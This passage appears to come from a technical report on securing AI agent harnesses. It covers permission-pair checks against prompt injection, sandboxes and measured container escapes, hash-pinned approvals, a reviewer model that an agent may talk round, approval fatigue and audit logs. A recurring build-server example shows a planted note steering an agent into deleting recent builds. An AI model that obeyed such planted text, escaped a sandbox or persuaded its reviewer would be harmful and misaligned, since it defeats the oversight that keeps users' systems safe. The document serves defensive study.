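In the security runs, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether a model follows an injected instruction. APC reduced the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from between 75% and 100%, depending on the set of tasks, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed things, such as calendar entries.

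How well APC prevents data theft depends heavily on the list of pairs. On InjecAgent, one of the public benchmarks, APC blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. APC also let through 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct attacks, because many needed only one permitted action.

Four of AgentDojo's deletion attacks succeeded because the list didn't forbid reading and then deleting. The build-server agent's list couldn't forbid that pair either, since the agent's job is to read the notes and delete files. A shell is also a problem because one command can both read a file and send it. A gateway that receives only the call to `run` would record one action, so APC needs a separate tool for each kind of action.

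APC lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when APC refused all such actions. The smaller drop depends on someone always being available to approve. Muruaga also corrected faults in each domain's policies before the final runs, so a developer who writes a list for unfamiliar tasks may see a larger drop in completed tasks.

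#### Splitting the permissions

A developer can instead give the two permissions to different agents. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network, and a researcher that has the network but can't read the source. They communicate only by mail. Let S be the source, M all the messages from the private agent, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information they use. If the messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, then

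```
I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits
```

I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information a message can hold. The researcher learns about the source only from the messages, so the researcher can't reveal more about the source than the messages do. The messages can't reveal more than they hold, and k bytes hold at most 8k bits. This limit applies however much the researcher sends.

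200 bytes of mail can carry at most 1,600 bits, far less than a large code base contains. But a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, so this bound doesn't protect a short secret. The bound also assumes that the timing and number of messages reveal nothing, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a length limit.

#### Working on a secret without releasing it

LACUNA can keep secret text in a wrapper named `Classified`, which comes from an earlier harness by some of the same researchers. A program can work on the wrapped text only by supplying a function that holds no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. For example, the function can analyse a contract but can't save, print or send the text.

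The function can contain another `agent` call, as long as the call goes to a trusted model on the user's own machine. That model reads the contract and writes code to analyse it, which the program runs. This code is an inner string, and the compiler checks it under the same restriction, so it can't send the contract anywhere either. The hosted model that planned the work never receives the contract.

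### What a sandbox stops

These methods require tools or a programming language that the harness controls, whereas a sandbox also works for ordinary shell commands and anything they start. On the build server, file isolation could make `/srv/builds` the only folder a command can change, so a bad command couldn't alter or delete the backups. Process isolation would hide other programs from the command, so it couldn't stop a running backup. Network isolation would keep it from sending files out. However, all code inside the sandbox still has the same ambient authority, so the build folder is no safer than before.

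*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows that their sandboxing defaults differ. On Linux, Codex by default runs commands in separate user, process and network namespaces. It also keeps folders such as `.git` and `.codex` read-only, even inside a folder the agent can write to. Claude Code has a comparable sandbox, but the user has to turn it on.

The read-only folders matter because a file written inside a sandbox can have effects outside it later. For instance, `.git` can hold scripts that Git runs automatically. Other machines may also run programs stored in the build folder, so a sandboxed command that altered a build instead of deleting it could do harm on those machines.

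Nesting complicates network isolation. If the outer string runs without a network, `ask` can't reach a model on a remote server. The agents in *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents with memory, ran in containers that kept the answers out of reach but left the network open, because the agents had to contact a hosted model. Their prompt prohibited any other network use but couldn't block it. On the build server, the harness itself could call the model and run only the inner string in a sandbox with no network.

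#### Testing the sandbox

A sandbox can be misconfigured without anyone noticing. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 Python tests that imitate what malicious code might try. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to read or change files, eight contact the outside world, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

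The tests ran on Dyff, a platform that assesses AI systems and executes untrusted code in restricted containers. Dyff blocked all outside communication and all the dangerous operations. But the tests also showed that code in the container could read environment variables, including keys, which led the team to review what was exposed. When the team ran the communication tests directly on a research laptop, every attempt to communicate succeeded.

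For the riskier tests, Rabin and colleagues checked whether code had permission to perform an operation, without carrying it out. The suite is therefore good at finding careless settings, but it doesn't show whether a determined attacker could break out of the sandbox.

#### How strong the walls are

A container shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. gVisor runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program between the code and the host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five products with their default settings. The third column shows how many different system calls, or requests to the host's kernel, each product made during the heavier of two workloads. The last column shows how many kernel features code inside the sandbox could reach,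 out of 14 linked to past exploits.

| Product | Type | Different system calls to the host | Risky features within reach (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |

The microVMs made the fewest kinds of request to the host, but two of them left at least as many risky features within reach as the container, Daytona, did. The same count is more serious in Daytona because the code's system calls go directly to the host's kernel. In a microVM, they go first to the guest's own kernel, and an attacker who took over that kernel would still have to escape the virtual machine.

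Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't combine their measurements into a ranking. They found that slow updates can matter as much as the design. The engine version that E2B installs by default on a customer's own servers hadn't changed for 399 days.

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest model they tested escaped from containers with deliberately planted weaknesses. They advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

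Stronger isolation makes an agent somewhat slower. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party components and lets them communicate only through controlled interfaces. The performance overhead was less than 30% for most of the queries its developers tested.

### What it costs to remove the shell

Removing the shell limits inner strings more than any sandbox around it, but the shell is also an agent's most flexible tool. Eisenach and colleagues measured the effect of losing it on the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks they also used to test sealed programs, with the same model and three attempts per task.

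| Harness | Tasks solved | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| Claude Code with no permission checks | 59.5% | 4.43 million |

The first two rows give the cleaner comparison because only the tools differ. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that an agent without a shell can do about two-thirds of what it can do with one, based on tasks solved at least once. But the agent had only 18 successful attempts without a shell, against 34 with one, so it is less reliable without a shell than the two-thirds figure suggests, although the sample is small.

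The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret. Eisenach and colleagues note that they had not tuned L3M's instructions, tool descriptions or handling of context as the makers of a commercial product would have. They expect its scores to rise and its token use to fall. Token use is similar in the first two rows, which supports them by suggesting that the extra tokens come from the harness and not from the restrictions. But Claude Code's shell could reach the network, while L3M's ordinary shell tool can't, so restrictions may account for part of the difference in scores.

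For the build-server job, an agent with a handle that can list and delete old builds would lose almost nothing by not having a shell. But a developer has to write such a handle for each new kind of job, and a shell already covers most of them.

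## Approving, pinning and undoing actions

An agent that keeps shell access will sometimes have permission to run a harmful command. Someone can still approve each command before it runs, and the harness can save the information needed to undo it afterwards. With a nested action string, it is easy to do either of these at the wrong time.

### Approving text that doesn't exist yet

If the harness asks the user for permission before it runs the build-server agent's outer string, the user sees a request to `ask` a model for a command and `run` the reply. The deletion command doesn't exist yet, so the user is approving whatever the called model returns, including the command with `-mtime -30` or one that a planted note produced.

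Ordinary scripts cause a milder version of this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without an approval prompt. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for users to judge the action. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits any code in the script. A user could read setup.py before approving the command, whereas the build-server agent's user has no file to read.

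The prompt therefore belongs inside `run`, next to the automatic checks, where the user can read the `find` command itself. This can mean many more prompts. The user would have to answer one for each of the 156 strings in the earlier tree.

### Changes after the approval

Approving an inner string does little good if a different string can run in its place. Suppose the outer string saves the called model's command to clean.sh, the user approves the command at 5 p.m., and a scheduler runs the file at 3 a.m. Anyone who can write to clean.sh during those ten hours, including the agent, can replace the command.

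The remedy is to pin the approved bytes with a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short digest, and changing the file changes the digest. The harness stores the digest of what the user saw and checks it before execution:

```
on approval:   approved = sha256(bytes_shown_to_user)

on execution:  data = read("clean.sh")
               if sha256(data) != approved:
                   refuse()
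               execute(data)
```

The last line runs the bytes that the harness just checked. If it reopened clean.sh, someone could change the file between the check and the execution.

A script can also stay the same while the files it uses change. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this happens in 20 public code repositories. Of 542 saved changes to files that a deployment or similar run reads, 296 did not touch the file that a person would have approved. All of them were ordinary development work. In one demonstration, Hossen edited a file that an approved deployment script loads. The edit gave the deployed service permission to write to a storage area, but the script's digest still matched.

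Hossen therefore proposes hashing every repository file that the run is configured to read. Under this scheme, a standing approval in these repositories would have needed renewal after about one change in ten. Listing the files is harder than hashing them. When Hossen had Codex and Claude Code do both, they computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, but 16 runs on one deployment produced five different sets of files. In two of those runs, the agent left out all 42 files that described the cloud resources. Hossen concludes that the checker should do the hashing and not rely on the agent for the list of files. It could instead use the inputs that the deployment tool reports.

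Some products already pin part of an approved action. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals*, an approval for a script covers the exact arguments, the working folder, the environment variables and a snapshot of one script file. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file, for instance because the command evaluates a string of code, it refuses to run the command based on an approval.

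Even an unchanged command can have a different effect when it runs later. The correct `find` command can select different files on Friday than it did on Monday. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the current state of the data and lets the agent use that approval only once. If a user approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid.

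On the build server, the harness could first run the command with `-print` in place of `-delete` and show the user the list of files. A reversed comparison would be fairly easy to notice, because the list would be full of this week's builds. After the user approves, the harness would delete only the listed files that hadn't changed since the list was made.

None of this makes it sufficient to approve the outer string, because the called model can write a new command every night while the digest of `run(ask(...))` still matches.

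### Separating writing from running

Eisenach and colleagues' harness, L3M, adds the rule that no party may both write code and run it. They adapted the rule from a memory protection that lets a program write to a region of memory or execute its contents, but not both.

The simplest example is a Makefile, a file that lists the commands for building a piece of software. An agent may edit the Makefile, but only a person can "bless" it. Blessing stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts its commands call. If even one character in any of these changes, the harness will not run the Makefile until a person blesses it again. The harness also accepts no arguments from the model when it runs the Makefile.

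A second example divides a build between two agents. The builder downloads the public components that the project needs while it has network access but no source code, then compiles the source without network access. The runner receives the finished program, which its parent identifies by hash. It can't change the program, has no network access, and can write only to a new output folder. A planted instruction that takes over the builder can produce a malicious program but can't start it, and one that takes over the runner can't alter the program.

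The hash proves only that the runner received the program its parent chose, so the arrangement fails if the parent passes on a malicious program. Eisenach and colleagues add that the builder needs its own sandbox, because compiling can run code.

`run(ask(...))` breaks the rule by design, because it sends the called model's reply straight to the shell. To follow the rule, the build server's harness would have to hold the reply until a person or a separate agent released it. This is little work if the clean-up command stays the same for months, but if the called model writes a new command every night, each one needs a review.

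### Choosing what to review

In L3M, an action's need for review depends on whether the harness can undo it and whether a person limited its reach in advance. The table shows whether some common actions need review under the default settings.

| Action | Can the harness undo it? | Did a person limit its reach? | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the agent's folders | Nothing to undo | Yes | No |
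| Change a file in the agent's folders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commit code to the agent's own branch | Yes, for the agent's own state | Yes | No |
| Push code to a named server | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch a page from a named website | No | Yes | No |
| Run a shell command in a sandbox | No | No | Yes |

The harness works out each tool's category from the kinds of access the tool uses. If a tool's declaration makes its actions look easier to undo than that access allows, the harness does not start.

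The rule for pushing code is debatable. Nobody can reliably take back a push, and a person who approved the server may not have approved sending it a password. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the categories show where to focus review but don't establish that an action is harmless.

The same tool can also be safe with one argument and destructive with another. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore sort actions into five classes of reversibility using rules that take the arguments into account. Their registry covers 536 tools. They applied the rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link an attack to a particular action. The rules required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the reversibility rules added nine approval requests.

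The classes are partly a matter of judgement. A reviewer with AI assistance settled on ratings for 148 cases, and only 75 of those ratings matched the registry.

### Undoing a deletion

Before one of L3M's file tools changes a file, the harness saves the old contents in Git's storage. A user can then rewind the agent to an earlier turn and restore every file those tools have changed since. Rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands, such as deleting files with `find`, because they don't go through the file tools.

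A harness that lets an agent delete files from the shell needs to make its own copy first. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving a snapshot of the affected resource before any destructive action. On the build server, that could look like this:

```
def run_deletion(command):
    saved = copy_folder("/srv/builds", to="/mnt/undo")
    if not saved.complete:
        raise Rejected("no complete copy")
    log(command, saved.id)
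    return shell(command)
```

Suppose the called model returns the command with `-mtime -30`, and every check and reviewer misses the mistake. The shell deletes the recent builds. When someone notices the next morning, the harness copies them back from `/mnt/undo`. Restoring the files works equally well if a planted note caused the deletion.

The copy has to be on another disk because the build disk is nearly full. The command must not have permission to change `/mnt/undo`, or it could delete the copy along with the originals. The copy takes up space until the company removes it, and if that happens before anyone notices the loss, the deletion becomes permanent.

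Restoring files can overwrite newer ones, such as a file that a build job has since written under an old name. L3M's model of an undo therefore doesn't restore a file whose contents have changed since the agent's edit. Restoring files also doesn't reverse what happened while they were missing, such as a failed installation at a customer's site.

A sent email is harder to undo than a deletion because the sender doesn't control the recipient's copy. The agent can restore its own records, but it can't take back a password the recipient has read. At best, it can take a compensating action, such as sending a correction or refunding a payment.

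*POLAR* (2026) describes two recovery systems for language-model agents. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions already taken. *Parallax* recommends human approval before any external action that cannot be reversed. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, rollback is uncommon, and the ability to undo external effects is rarer still.

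### Review by another model

L3M doesn't send every risky call straight to a person. A second model, which has no tools, reviews the call first:

1. The reviewer reads the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's reason for the call. It returns a verdict of "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a safer way to do the work.
2. The agent receives the verdict and can keep the call, switch to another method or withdraw it. If it keeps a call with a "safe" verdict, the harness runs it.
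3. If the agent keeps a call with a "wild" verdict, it has to defend the call, and the reviewer judges it again. By default there is one such extra round.
4. If they still disagree, the harness asks a person. When nobody is present, it rejects the call unless the user has chosen otherwise.

For example, an agent might ask to search a source folder with the shell command `grep`. The reviewer can suggest L3M's own search tool, which does the same job and needs no review. The harness treats the call as wild if it can't reach the reviewer or if the reviewer's reply contains no verdict.

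Eisenach and colleagues measured this exchange on the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks from their other experiments. The agent was Claude Opus 5, and the reviewer was the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer checked only shell calls, which made up about a quarter of all tool calls.

The reviewer eventually judged about 90% of the shell calls safe. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew another 2%. The remaining 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle, so an agent that made 100 shell calls would interrupt its user two or three times.

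The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" only about two-thirds of the time. When it wasn't, the second round ended in "safe" about nine times in ten. The agent may have supplied context that the reviewer lacked, or it may have persuaded the reviewer without adding any. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and the difference matters a great deal if a planted instruction has taken over the agent.

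With review, each attempt used roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. Each reviewed call took a median of 8.6 seconds longer. The next table counts only successful attempts, for which the increases were somewhat larger.

| Review of shell calls | Tasks solved | Model calls per success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 million |
| On, unresolved calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 million |
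| On, unresolved calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 million |

With 37 tasks, the differences in the number solved could easily be due to chance. These figures measure the overhead of review, not how many harmful calls the reviewer caught or missed.

OpenAI reduces the burden of review by reviewing only actions that need to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from the company's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewer model, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. These counts don't show what share of harmful actions the reviewer catches.

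A reviewer model that sees only the outer string misses the same things a person would. It also relies on the agent's stated reason, which may not mention that part of a command came from notes.txt.

### How carefully people read prompts

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single command.

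Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks each tool call, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

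Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. The gap is still too large to dismiss.

Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read permission requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. Of these, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

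Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who didn't (43%), although this doesn't show that the knowledge made anyone less careful.

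People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, though 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. The prompts were few and in plain language, which may partly explain why these participants did better than Anthropic's testers. The excessive actions were also different in kind, and some, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were fairly harmless.

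In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven excessive actions, but participants approved 46% of them. A reviewer model can therefore flag an excessive action and still fail to prevent it, because the participant may approve it.

The best argument for human approval is that the user may know something that neither the agent nor the reviewer does. If the user wants to keep an old release build and never mentioned it, only the user can spot it on the list of files to delete. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

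The evidence against relying on user approval is strongest for long sessions with many technical approval prompts, which a deep chain of action strings would produce. It makes more sense to let the harness handle the actions it can undo, have a model review most of the rest, and ask the user only about a few irreversible ones. For those, the approval prompt should show what the command would do as well as its text.

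### What the log must record

If a harmful command gets through, someone has to trace its source, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. An ordinary log may not be enough either, since the build-server agent's record leaves out the `find` command.

To trace an inner string, each record needs a number and a reference to the records that led to it. A log for the build server might look like this:

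```
17  action string   run(ask("Write one...", read("notes.txt")))
18  file read       for 17; notes.txt, digest 9c1e..., last edit by contractor 4
19  model call      for 17; model and version; full prompt, including 18
20  reply           to 19; "find /srv/builds -type f -mtime -30 -delete"
21  approval        of 20; digest 52ab..., by Ana, 16:58
22  saved copy      before 20; /mnt/undo/0412
23  execution       of 20; account, folder, start time
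24  result          of 23; exit status 0, no output
```

An investigator can start with the deletion in record 23 and work back to the reply, the prompt and the version of notes.txt that went into it. If the harness repaired the reply before running it, the log must include both versions. If a subagent made the model call, the log must include that agent's identity and any memory it inherited. Record 22 has to exist before the deletion because nobody can create the saved copy afterwards.

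L3M writes each record before running the action it authorises. If the machine crashes during a deletion, the log still contains the command, but the result may be missing, in which case someone has to check the folder. The agent can't edit the log, so a planted instruction can't erase its own traces.

Even with a complete log, an investigator can't prove which sentence influenced the model. The prompt in record 19 contains both the request and the notes, and the reversed comparison could be the model's own mistake. The investigator can send the prompt again with and without a suspicious sentence and compare the replies. This takes many repetitions because replies vary at random, and it requires access to the same version of the model.
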